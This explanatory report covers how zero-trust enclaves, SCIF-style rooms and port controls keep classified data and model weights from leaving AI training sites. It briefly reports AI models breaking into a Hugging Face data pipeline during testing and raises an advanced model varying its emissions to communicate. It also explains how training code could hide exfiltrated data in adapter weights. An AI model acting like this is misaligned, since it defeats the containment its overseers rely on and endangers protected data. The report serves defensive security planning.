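# Zero-Trust Secure Enclaves for AI Training: How They Block Data Export and What Trained Models Can Still Carry Out

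## What a secure enclave for AI training is and what it must keep in

A secure enclave is a closed set of rooms, machines and networks in which an organisation processes data that must stay there. Militaries, health services and statistics offices have long used enclaves to let approved people analyse confidential records. Training an AI model inside one is newer and harder to contain, because it turns the protected data into a large file of numbers that somebody usually wants to use elsewhere. Many current designs follow zero trust, a security approach that checks each access request on its own merits rather than trusting it because of where it comes from. The controls exist to govern egress, meaning any movement of data out of the enclave, by network, device, paper or person.

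Chip makers use "enclave" for something far smaller, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner and operating system cannot read. The general term for this feature is trusted execution environment (TEE). A guarded computer room may have no TEE, and TEEs can also run in commercial data centres alongside many other customers' programs. When a supplier promises that data never leave the enclave, the buyer therefore has to ask whether that means a building or a protected area of a chip.

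### The Pentagon's plan

On 17 March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could train models on classified data. A data centre accredited by the government for secret work would hold both the data and a copy of a company's model. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company employees would see them rarely and only with a security clearance. Officials intended to try the method on unclassified material first, according to The Decoder's summary of the story.

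Until then, models on classified networks could read secret documents but could not be trained on them. When a model reads a document, it holds the text in temporary memory, which the operator can wipe after the model answers. Training changes the model's weights. Whatever the weights retain of a surveillance report goes wherever the model file goes, and may reach anyone who can question the model, including staff with no clearance for that report.

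As of early December 2026, there were no public reports that such training had begun. Officials have announced only the use of AI models. In May the Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, named eight companies that would deploy AI on its networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Level 6 covers secret data, and level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quoted Under Secretary Emil Michael's estimate that about 90% of the classified work that ran on Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers after a contract dispute.

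The companies' earlier contracts come somewhat closer to the plan. Reporters obtained more than 400 pages of them for The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Under these contracts, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI may receive benchmark datasets (collections of test questions for measuring a model) and briefings on military missions. A February 2026 amendment also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military units. None of this is training on secrets, but the government blacked out so much of the text that such training cannot be ruled out.

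### One training job from start to finish

A hypothetical agency holds two million field reports, about 6 gigabytes of text, and wants a model that drafts summaries the way its analysts do.

Its staff copy the reports into the enclave and remove those the project has no right to use. The AI company delivers a base model that it has already trained on general text. Engineers bring in the training code and the libraries it relies on. These libraries are ready-made software packages, often hundreds of them, written mostly by outsiders. Chip drivers and updates arrive by the same route. The engineers also enter in person, carrying their passes and, unless someone stops them, their phones.

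The training program takes a small batch of reports, has the model predict each next fragment of text, measures the error, and adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce it. It repeats this thousands of times. It also logs events and metrics, such as the average error, and saves the whole model every few hours in case a machine fails. When the error stops falling, staff give the model test questions, store the answers, and pick the saved copy that did best. Someone then asks to move that copy out of the enclave, perhaps only to another classified network where analysts will use it, or perhaps back to the company. The other copies stay on disk until someone deletes them.

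| What crosses the boundary | Direction | Size in this example | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field reports | In | 6 GB | The secrets themselves |
| Base model | In | 2 TB | The company's main asset, and any behaviour that someone hid in it beforehand |
| Code, libraries, drivers | In | Megabytes to tens of gigabytes | Flaws, or a supplier's hidden instructions |
| Staff | In and out | | Knowledge, notes, devices |
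| Final weights, or an adapter | Out | 2 TB, or about 8 GB | Traces of the reports |
| Checkpoints | Out, if someone copies them | Up to 14 TB each | Traces of the reports, plus the state of the training run |
| Logs | Out | Megabytes | File names, user names, records quoted in error messages |
| Metrics | Out | Kilobytes | Very little, unless the code picks the numbers in order to signal |
| Test answers | Out | Megabytes | Passages that the model reproduces |
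| Screens | Out | One photograph | Whatever was on display |

Model artefacts are the files that training produces. Even the small ones, which are easy to overlook, should be checked before they leave the enclave. When a program fails to process a malformed record, for example, it often prints the record in its error message, so the log accidentally records secret data.

People can also carry information out without taking a file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the US policy research organisation RAND, notes that some of the know-how of building AI models can pass in a brief conversation or from an observed screen. It also points out that an organisation can gather a model's weights in one place and lock them up, whereas know-how is spread over code, documents, conversations and people. A name or location from a field report is similarly hard to contain, because file controls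 cannot get it back once an engineer has read it.

### Weights, checkpoints and adapters

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they are the model. The program that does arithmetic with them is short by comparison and much the same from one model to the next. The size of the file depends on how many weights there are and how many bits the computer uses to store each. A model with a trillion weights (engineers also say "parameters") at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each takes

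1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes.

A pocket-sized external drive can hold that. Rounding each weight to 4 bits after training shrinks the file to half a terabyte, usually with a modest loss of quality. At the small end of the range, a model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, often with the state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that calculates how much to change each weight. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, typically at 4 bytes each, and many training programs also keep a more exact 4-byte copy of the 2-byte weight itself. A checkpoint with all of these takes 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for the trillion-weight model. A run of several weeks can leave dozens of checkpoints, and a thief needs only one. Copies of the weights also end up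 on other machines. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that some researchers at AI companies still had weights on their own laptops, and expected this to become less common.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged base model. In the most common kind, low-rank adaptation, the engineer freezes a *d* × *d* matrix of weights and trains two smaller matrices, one *d* × *r* and the other *r* × *d*. The program adds their product to the frozen matrix. With *d* = 8,192 and *r* = 16, the frozen matrix holds about 67 million numbers and the two smaller ones hold 262,144 in total, or 256 times fewer. At that ratio, adapters for an entire trillion-weight model take up about 8 gigabytes.

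The people who run an enclave can limit their review to the adapter, a fairly small file, because the company already has the base model and only the adapter was trained on the protected data. But at 8 gigabytes, the adapter is larger than the agency's entire archive of reports, so in principle it could hold every one of them. An adapter also works only with the base model it was trained for. If the Pentagon had trained adapters for Anthropic's models, its change of suppliers in 2026 would have meant taking the same secrets out of storage and training again.

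### Two assets, often with two owners

In the Pentagon's plan, the department owns the data and a company owns the base model. The department worries that secrets will get out, and the company worries that someone in a building it does not control will copy its model.

The second fear, theft of the model's weights, is partly economic, because a thief avoids the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) to run a finished model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warned that a thief can also remove the safeguards, many of which are in the weights, and pass on an unrestricted version.

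Defences that work well for a model's weights work poorly for data. Stealing a working model means copying nearly all of a very large file, and one of RAND's working assumptions is that this size helps the defender, because terabytes are hard to copy unnoticed. A single line may be enough for someone stealing data. A company can also put the weights behind an interface that runs the model without revealing them, since hardly anyone needs to see them directly, but someone has to look at the data to clean it and to check what the model has learned from it.

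RAND left training data out of its study, partly because AI companies often scrape the data from public sources or buy them from commercial dealers, and so don't have exclusive control over them. A classified enclave, by contrast, is built to protect training data that its owner does control exclusively.

A rule that no weights may ever leave the enclave would protect both assets. The company's and the department's interests differ when the trained model is meant to leave. The company may be content to get its own model back, but the department has to find out what the model now contains.

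### Who might take them

A careless employee is also a threat, one who means no harm but might copy a checkpoint to a shared disk to track down a bug. RAND's list of ways around a security system includes wrong settings and extra, less secure copies of sensitive data, and either can occur without an attacker.

A malicious insider has a pass, a legitimate reason to be in the room and some idea of which logs people read. Insiders may act out of grievance, for a bribe or under blackmail, or they may have applied for the job on someone else's behalf. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies. They disagreed about much but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

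A malicious code supplier doesn't need to enter the building, because her package runs beside the data with whatever permissions the training program has. She still needs a way to get the data out, and she could hide it in any file due for release, including the trained model. Protecting against supplier code therefore depends partly on inspecting outgoing files.

Outside intruders start with less access than insiders and have to get in through stolen passwords, unpatched software or a device they persuade someone to plug in. RAND mentioned a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of the computer it is plugged into.

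A state can patiently combine all of these methods and add some that few others can manage. Its agencies may reach into air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, or reconstruct data from the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off. RAND's list extends to armed break-ins and military takeover. For scale, RAND cited press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

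It is hard to tell how often anyone has used such means against AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had counted at least one leading model, arguably two, whose weights leaked; its references suggest these were models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Both statements can be true if theft means a break-in and a leak means that someone with a copy passed it on. The lack of documented thefts is weak evidence that none occurred, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

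### RAND's five security levels

Many people in the field compare defences with attackers using the scale from RAND's 2024 study. It sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defines each security level (SL) by the class of attacker that a system can probably withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | What the system can probably withstand | Typical attackers |
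|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and skilled hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Individual professionals, and capable groups for which the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Large criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can mount over 100 such operations a year |
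| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, when they want this target most |

RAND based its security levels on a list of 38 attack methods. For each method and class of attacker, experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with ordinary protection. If the score was above 1, the matching security level had to include a countermeasure. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for one or both of the state-level classes, so only SL4 or SL5 has to counter them.

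The lower half of the scale is more reliable than the upper half because the experts largely agreed on what amateurs and criminals can do but differed widely on what states can do, especially with physical intrusion and signals that leak from equipment. RAND said the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

RAND's scale covers insider threats only from SL3 upward. RAND warned that insiders are among the biggest risks to a system at SL2, so an organisation worried about its own staff has to start at SL3. The scale also measures protection against the theft of model weights, so a system could earn a high level by preventing terabytes from leaving quickly, yet still let out a single confidential field report.

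Later work has built on the scale. RAND's 2026 study adapts it to know-how, with 44 methods of attack and five parallel levels. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed a national effort to reach the top level. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for data centres.

AI companies have mostly promised less security than a defence ministry needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some have committed to stopping crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers criminal groups, corporate spies and employees. It covers state programmes only where they use broad, untargeted techniques, though Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later. A defence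 ministry also has to plan for foreign intelligence services that specifically target its secrets. Classified data would probably be less safe at a company with ASL-3-level protection than where it came from, which is a good practical reason for the Pentagon to bring the model to the data.

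## How zero trust decides who and what may touch the data

Many older networks have strong defences only at the edge. An intruder who gets past the firewall can move between machines with little resistance, and an insider is already past it. Zero trust instead checks access to each dataset, machine and service, and repeats the check for every new session. John Kindervag coined the term at the research firm Forrester, though the US military had already published a similar plan called "black core".

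*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the usual reference. It is mainly for civilian, unclassified systems, but the military's guidance also draws on it. Zero trust aims to decide each access request accurately while assuming that an attacker is already on the network. Each decision should also follow least privilege, giving people and programs only the permissions their task needs.

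### The parts of a decision

NIST uses the term "subject" for whoever requests access, usually a combination of a person, the program she is using and the device it runs on. A policy enforcement point sits between the subject and the data, where it opens, monitors and closes connections. It is controlled by the policy decision point, which has two parts. The policy engine checks each request against the rules, approves or denies it, and logs the decision. The policy administrator then carries out the decision by issuing a credential for the session and instructing the enforcement point to allow the connection, or by instructing it to keep the connection closed. These instructions travel separately from the data, so a hijacked training machine can't simply order the enforcement point to let it in.

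The engine draws on several signals.

| Signal | What the policy engine checks | A reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether this person or program is on the approved list | The project's approval has ended |
| Device health | Software versions, missing updates, known flaws | The machine missed a security update |
| Data label | Whether the subject may see data this sensitive | The project is approved for secret data and the file is top secret |
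| Time and place | When and from where the request comes | An accountant logs in at night from an unfamiliar location |
| Behaviour | How the request compares with earlier ones | A personnel clerk who opens 20 to 30 records a day suddenly opens more than 100 |

The engine can combine these signals in two ways. Under a criteria-based rule, the subject has to pass every test. Under a score-based rule, the engine weights each signal and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose identity counts for 0.5, device health for 0.3 and behaviour for 0.2, and the threshold is 0.65. A request with a valid identity and normal behaviour from an infected machine scores 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7 and gets in. Scores adapt faster to changing conditions, which is why Rose and colleagues see advantages in them. For classified data, however, it seems safer to make identity, device health and label strict requirements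 and use a score only to add further checks.

Behaviour is a weaker signal for training jobs than for people. The alarm about the clerk works because a clerk needs few records. A training job normally reads the whole archive, often several times, so a job that steals all of it reads as much as a legitimate one. Monitors would have to check other things, such as how much the job writes.

### One request, step by step

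The hypothetical agency with two million field reports could handle its training job like this:

1. An engineer signs in from a registered workstation with a password and a hardware key, and submits the job. Her request lists the exact version of the code, the dataset and the output folder.
2. The enclave's scheduler starts the job on one of its machines. An identity service confirms this and gives the job a workload identity, a signed certificate that identifies a running program rather than a person. It names the project, the code version and the machine. The service may also ask for attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the code it is running.
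3. The job asks to read the field reports. The gate in front of the storage system holds the request and passes it on for a decision.
4. The policy engine checks the certificate, the machine's health, the label on the reports, the project's approved dates and the job's recent activity. It approves the request and logs the decision.
5. The policy administrator issues a credential that works for one hour, for this dataset only and for reading only, and sets the gate to accept it.
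6. The storage system mounts the dataset read-only. The job can open the files but can't change, delete or add any.
7. The job asks separately for permission to write to its output folder, because permission to use one resource never carries over to another. Attempts to write anywhere else fail.
8. Every hour the job has to renew its credentials. If someone has withdrawn the project's approval, or the machine has failed a health check, the administrator closes the connection. It also does so when the job ends.

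Mounting the data read-only keeps a faulty or malicious job from corrupting the reports or leaving something in the dataset for another project to pick up. Reviewers can find everything the job has produced in the single output folder, but only if its logs and error messages go there too.

Short-lived credentials can interrupt a training run. A three-week run renews each one about 500 times, and if the policy engine is offline when a renewal is due, the run stops. Rose and colleagues warn that an outage of such components can halt an organisation's work. An agency can run several copies of them to reduce this risk, and regular checkpoints limit how much training it loses.

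A thief with a stolen password fails at step 1 because he doesn't have the hardware key. If he tricks the engineer into approving his login, he still needs a registered workstation. If he gets one too, he can reach everything the engineer can. Rose and colleagues concede this and expect attackers to concentrate on accounts that already have the access those attackers want.

An unregistered laptop plugged into the enclave's network fails at step 4. It can easily fake an approved machine's network address, but it doesn't have the secret key that goes with that machine's certificate. Under the older model, being on the internal network might have been enough to get access.

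The over-broad service account is harder to deal with. A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. Teams often create one for all their training jobs, let it read everything so that no job fails overnight, and store its permanent key in a settings file. Anyone who finds the file can read every dataset. Steps 4 and 5 prevent this by tying permission to one job, one dataset and one hour, but only if someone has written a narrow rule. If the rule lets any training job read any dataset, all the checks pass and the account is as dangerous as before.

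Rules also tend to get broader over time. NIST's guide describes a "tuning" phase after installation, when the system wrongly refuses legitimate requests, and the quickest fix is to loosen the rule. Anyone who can edit the rules can grant themselves access, so the agency has to log and audit each change.

The location of the gateway also matters. Rose and colleagues describe an arrangement for older systems that can't each have their own gateway, in which a single one sits at the boundary of an entire data centre. They note that it may be unable to protect each resource individually, and that users may see resources they have no right to access. An enclave built this way controls who enters but leaves much of the risk from people already inside. Network segmentation, which divides the interior into separate zones, reduces that risk.

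### Labels, scanners and logs

The policy engine relies on correct data labels. Its access rules can work perfectly and still expose data that is mislabeled or stored in an unapproved location. *Data Pillar*, guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes a scenario in which a sensitive dataset is marked as public. A routine check catches the mistake, and staff correct the label and restrict access. In another scenario, an automated inventory finds an unencrypted dataset in an unapproved cloud location.

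NSA also recommends carrying labels over when a system transforms data. Training is arguably such a transformation. The cautious policy would give the weights the highest label in the training data, so one secret report among two million public ones would make the whole model secret. The agency would then have to formally lower the label before it could use the model on a less protected network.

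Data-loss-prevention (DLP) software scans files and messages and blocks or flags those that contain protected material. It typically looks for labels, patterns such as identity numbers, or passages that match known documents. In a training job, DLP could catch readable outputs such as a field report quoted in an error message or repeated in the model's test answers. It is close to useless on the weights, because a model that can recite a report doesn't store it as searchable text. A clean scan of an 8-gigabyte adapter is therefore almost no evidence that the adapter is safe to release. Encryption similarly hides a file's text from the scanner.

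Logs record who asked for what, what the engine decided and which connections followed. They help in investigating leaks and noticing unusual requests, if someone reads them. Rose and colleagues point out that stored traffic records and access rules also show an attacker how the network is laid out and which accounts are most valuable, so both need the strictest access restrictions. A log for the example job would show that the job read the field reports and wrote 8 gigabytes, but not what it wrote.

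### When one person's approval is not enough

All the checks so far let an approved person act alone. Dual authorisation requires two people to approve the most dangerous actions. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* applies it to operations on protected model weights, and requires at least one of the two people to have passed the highest of its five levels of staff vetting. The standard calls for technical enforcement, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works without the other's.

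Under the standard, each organisation lists the commands that need approval from two people. The example agency might include copying a checkpoint out of the output folder, adding a dataset to a project and changing the access rules. It shouldn't include the hourly renewals, because people who have to approve 500 routine requests soon stop reading them.

Requiring a second approver makes it harder for a lone insider, or a thief with one person's credentials, to do damage. The rule does much less against two people who conspire, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. It is also weak when the second person relies on the first one's description of the file, since both can then approve an adapter without knowing what is in it.

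### The Pentagon's zero-trust programme

The US Defense Department is attempting all this in every part of its organization. Its 2022 strategy has seven pillars: users, devices, applications and workloads, data, networks, automation, and visibility (meaning logs and their analysis). Under these it lists 152 activities, 91 in the "target level" and 61 in an advanced level. The target level is the minimum that each part of the department must reach by 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal 2027. A July 2025 memo applies it to classified as well as unclassified systems, according to *Zero Trust for Operational Technology*, from the department's chief information officer.

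The target-level list includes most of the controls in the worked example. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) divides the 91 activities into a discovery phase with 14, a first phase with 36 and a second with 41. The activities include denying users and devices access by default, managing certificates for programs and machines, labelling data and using the labels to block leaks. NSA released the detailed instructions for the last two phases on 30 January 2026, only 20 months before the deadline (NSA, 2026).

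Progress has been slow. In February 2025 the department's 58 components had completed 14% of the target-level activities, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*. That figure is nearly two years old, so it is a poor guide to current progress. Two months later, the department's inspector general published *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025), which examined 11 of 45 component-level plans and found 7 complete. One agency had submitted no plan, and another couldn't finish its plan because it didn't yet know what equipment it owned. The auditors mostly checked whether the plans met a legal requirement, so a complete plan doesn't prove that the controls work.

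The same audit examined Thunderdome, a shared set of zero-trust tools from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the military's network infrastructure. By January 2025, Thunderdome covered 85 of the 91 activities. Components can therefore get most of what they need without designing it themselves, though they still have to install the tools and write sensible rules.

DoD OIG noted that the department's chief information officer is responsible for zero trust on the secret network, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence is responsible on the main top-secret network. An AI company training models on both networks would probably have to satisfy both authorities.

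The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found similar gaps. It reviewed 24 of the department's business IT programmes and found that four had no plan for meeting the 2027 deadline (GAO, 2025). Civilian agencies are also behind on planning. According to GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance as They Refine Zero Trust* (2026), 17 of 22 had not fully followed federal guidance, and officials blamed shortages of staff and money, among other things.

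In November 2026 the deadline still stood, but DISA was only then looking for a company to prototype a department-wide identity system, which it called the "critical first layer" of the design (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). DISA's director, Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, said that running a zero-trust environment was "non-trivial" and that expecting a military command to manage one without training was "a dream" (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*).

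Later that month, hackers reportedly broke into Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform, potentially exposing tactical, personnel and logistics data (Stone and Satter (2026), in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*). Experts told Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*, that zero trust keeps changing and has no end state. The breach by itself doesn't show whether zero trust failed on Cloud One or wasn't fully in place there. But it is a reason to ask for test results, rather than a list of completed activities, before putting secret training data on any such platform.

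### What the law requires of AI suppliers

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, adds requirements specifically for AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the department to write a framework of physical and computer security standards for the AI systems it acquires. The framework covers the model weights, the source code, and the methods and data used in development, and it must address insiders, poisoned training data, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of systems or data.

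The department must bind its contractors to these practices by changing its procurement rules or taking similar action. This applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host the AI, so it could reach both a model's developer and the cloud provider that runs it. The strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the legal category that includes classified networks. However, the department must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI down. Congress set no deadline for the framework and asked only for a status update within 180 days, by mid-June 2026.

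*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) did set a deadline for a department-wide policy on AI security, also in mid-June 2026, with a report on existing practices due by 31 August. The policy must cover data leakage, model extraction (reconstructing a model by querying it), and serialization attacks, which hide harmful code in a saved model file. Neither section mentions zero trust or sets rules for releasing a model trained on classified data. A contractor could plausibly meet every storage and hosting requirement for a model and still have no agreed way to decide whether it may be released.

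### An authorised job can compute anything

Rose and colleagues use an airport to illustrate the limit of their design. Passengers pass through a security checkpoint and then mix freely in the boarding area, where everyone counts as trusted. The checkpoint can't apply further rules to people already past it. The remedy is to move the checkpoint closer to what needs protection and make the trusted area as small as possible.

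In the training example, the trusted area is about as small as it can get, with one job, one dataset and one output folder. Inside it, the job can run any calculation. It can train a model that summarises reports, but it can also compress the 6 gigabytes of reports to perhaps 2, scramble the result so that it looks like random numbers, and write it into the file meant for the adapter. In both cases an approved program reads approved data and writes a large file to an approved place. The policy engine has no basis for allowing one and refusing the other, because its rules cover access to the data and not the meaning of the output.

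One response is to approve the code as well as the job. The SL5 standard permits only tested and cryptographically signed software on the systems that handle protected weights, and it bans interactive coding there. This would stop an engineer from adding an unapproved ten-line copying script. But a signature proves only that someone approved the code and that nobody has changed it since. Reviewers must still spot malicious training code, which is difficult because legitimate training code also turns secret data into billions of numbers. Approving each operation separately doesn't solve this either. The standard warns that attackers can combine individually authorised operations to take data out, and that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent it.

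AI agents make the problem more pressing. Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick a software agent into using permissions the attacker lacks, and they considered it an open question how agents that manage security systems should prove their identity. After AI models from OpenAI reportedly broke into a data pipeline at the AI company Hugging Face during testing, Stanton told Harper that the same defences work whether or not an AI system means harm. That is reasonable for a system trying to get in from outside, but less reassuring for an agent that an engineer has authorised to write and launch training jobs, since it already has valid credentials and a legitimate reason to read the data.

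NIST's catalogue of security controls separates access from information flow. Access rules determine who may read information, while flow rules determine where it may travel, regardless of who reads it later. An enclave for AI training needs both. Zero trust can keep most people and programs away from the field reports and confine an approved job's output to one folder. Other controls have to keep the contents of that folder, and anything an engineer could carry out by hand, from leaving the building.

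## Guarded rooms, blocked USB ports and removable media

An engineer with a valid pass can leave the building with a copied drive, a photograph of a screen, a printout or a page of notes. Network access rules can't stop her from carrying these out. An enclave therefore also needs rules for the building, the ports on its computers and every object people bring in or take out.

### Rooms for intelligence material

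The best-known US standard for such rooms covers sensitive compartmented information (SCI), intelligence that only people approved for a particular source or programme may see. *ICD 705*, a 2010 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, allows people to process, store, use or discuss SCI only in an accredited sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). Many secret documents are not SCI and don't need a SCIF, so the kind of room the Pentagon needs depends on the data it trains on.

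The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) turns the directive into rules for walls, doors, alarms and daily operation. An accrediting official and the site's security manager assess the threats to each site, and they can accept a substitute for a standard safeguard or ask for additional ones. They should start before anyone designs the building or orders materials. The Center also warns that manufacturers' claims about prefabricated rooms and containers may be inaccurate, and that officials may not be able to accredit these products without changes. An agency that wants to buy its AI chips in ready-made data-centre containers should first check whether the containers can be accredited.

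Guards have to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if staff lock SCI in approved containers whenever they leave, and within 5 minutes if it is in open storage. A running training cluster can't be locked in a container, so it would presumably count as open storage.

The standard is going to change, though it isn't clear when. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) described an update from earlier that year, aimed partly at radio-frequency and electromagnetic threats, as the largest in 15 years. The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) says that a January 2025 memo gave every SCIF in the United States until the end of 2028 to meet ICD 705. But on 4 May 2026 another memo withdrew the compliance planning that contractors had built around that deadline. The property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield reports that the 2021 specification still applies,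 that a revision is coming, and that existing accreditation won't exempt a building from it. Anyone building a classified AI data centre now should probably allow for more shielding than the current specification requires.

In July 2026 CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to large AI companies, announced that it would run its cloud platform inside SCIF-accredited data centres for US intelligence and defence agencies. Its partner, the defence contractor Leidos, will handle accreditation and security design (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*).

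### Red and Black Zones

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adapts ICD 705 for AI companies. It divides a site into Red Zones, where people and machines may handle protected models and secrets, and Black Zones, which have no network path to that information. The two can be in the same building. Any computer that can reach protected information over the network has to be in a Red Zone, including the one on a researcher's desk. A company with a data centre in Texas and researchers in San Francisco would need Red Zones in both places, and nobody could work with protected information from home.

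A Red Zone is fully enclosed by walls, floor and ceiling. It is soundproofed and has no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, where sensors check that only one person has come in. This stops someone from following a colleague through an open door or using a borrowed pass. Emersion Design's *Secure Design* (2026) describes the vestibule as optional in an ordinary SCIF.

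Only staff with the standard's highest level of vetting may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including repair technicians, needs a continuous escort, and the company logs what they do. The two-person rule works best when both people understand the work, because a guard watching an engineer type would notice a phone but probably not a command that copies a checkpoint.

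Red Zones allow no wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video-conferencing equipment. Engineers must remove or disable the wireless parts of any computer they install. The government's specification is less strict. Its chapter on portable recording devices covers approved uses as well as prohibitions. The stricter rule seems right for an AI enclave, because few people need a phone to train a model and a phone combines a camera, a microphone, a radio and storage.

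The SL5 rules are weaker than ICD 705 in one respect, because they give the accrediting official's role to a chief security officer or site security manager, which means the company approves its own rooms. That may be unavoidable for a private project, but an agency that places its data in such a room would want its own inspectors.

The draft is also untested. Nevo wrote that no existing facility could make full use of the most advanced AI while defending it against the most capable states. He proposed small government pilot sites that would run models but not do the main training, followed by full-scale centres costing tens of billions of dollars.

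### Shielding against stray signals

All electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals, and some of these reveal what the equipment is doing. Bell Labs engineers discovered this during the Second World War in their encryption machines, whose signals revealed patterns in the messages. The problem and its countermeasures now go by the codeword TEMPEST, according to the Society of American Military Engineers' *Creating SCIFs that Secure and Inspire*.

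Red Zones have radio shielding in their walls and filtered power supplies, because a computer's radio emissions and power use both vary with its work. Racks that process protected models also need their own shielded cabinets. These must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of 10 billion. The standard requires these precautions partly because an advanced model might vary the emissions on purpose to communicate.

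An accredited SCIF won't automatically provide this much shielding. According to *In Compliance Magazine*, ICD 705's recommended construction methods fall short of NSA 94-106, the specification that the SL5 standard uses for its racks. A certified TEMPEST specialist decides how much shielding each SCIF needs, so an AI company renting space in one would have to ask for the site's shielding measurements.

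Cables that carry traffic out of a Red Zone from machines holding protected weights must run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted. Ordinary SCIF rules require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

### Blocking USB, layer by layer

Two controls in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, apply directly to USB. SC-41 requires an organisation to disable or remove ports and disc drives on the machines it specifies, either physically or through settings. MP-7 requires it to restrict or prohibit types of storage media, and bans portable drives that have no identifiable owner. The organisation chooses which ports, machines and media types the controls cover, so a lax enclave can comply with both while restricting little. A strict enclave might use SC-41 to disable every port except those on two transfer stations, and MP-7 to prohibit all media except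 its own numbered drives.

**Absent or sealed ports.** If a machine has no USB ports, nobody can plug in a storage stick, phone or malicious cable, and no software error can re-enable a port that isn't there. Where a machine already has ports, staff can fill them with resin, fit locking plugs or put the machine in a cage. But workstations need a keyboard and mouse, which usually connect by USB, and anyone who can reach the keyboard's plug can unplug it and connect another device. Monitors and docking stations often have spare ports too. Training servers have a bigger weakness because their storage disks are designed to slide out for repair, so a technician can take one without touching a USB port. Locked racks protect against this, as does encrypting the disks and keeping the encryption keys elsewhere.

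**Firmware settings.** Firmware is the built-in software that starts a computer before the operating system loads. Administrators can use it to switch off ports and block startup from an external drive. Otherwise, someone could start the computer from her own drive and run her own operating system, where the installed system's rules don't apply. Firmware generally can't distinguish a keyboard from a storage stick, so it has to allow both or neither on a given port. Anyone with the firmware password can undo the settings.

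Many servers also contain a small management computer that lets administrators repair them remotely. It can present a file from an administrator's laptop to the server as if someone had plugged in a USB drive. Sealing the ports doesn't prevent this, so administrators have to turn the function off separately and keep the management network inside the enclave.

When someone plugs in a USB device, it sends the operating system its maker, its model, usually a serial number, and one or more device classes, such as storage, keyboard, camera or network adapter. The operating system uses this information to choose a driver. Administrators can configure it to block all storage devices except those with listed serial numbers, and to make even those read-only. This stops employees' personal drives and USB sticks found in the car park, which are probably the most common cases.

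A rule that blocks only the USB storage class can miss a phone, which may identify itself as a camera or media player, and a network adapter, which opens a connection to another machine. Blocking every device class and listing the exceptions is safer. Serial numbers are weak evidence of identity because an attacker can build a device that reports the serial number of an approved drive, so the enclave's own drives should also authenticate with a cryptographic key.

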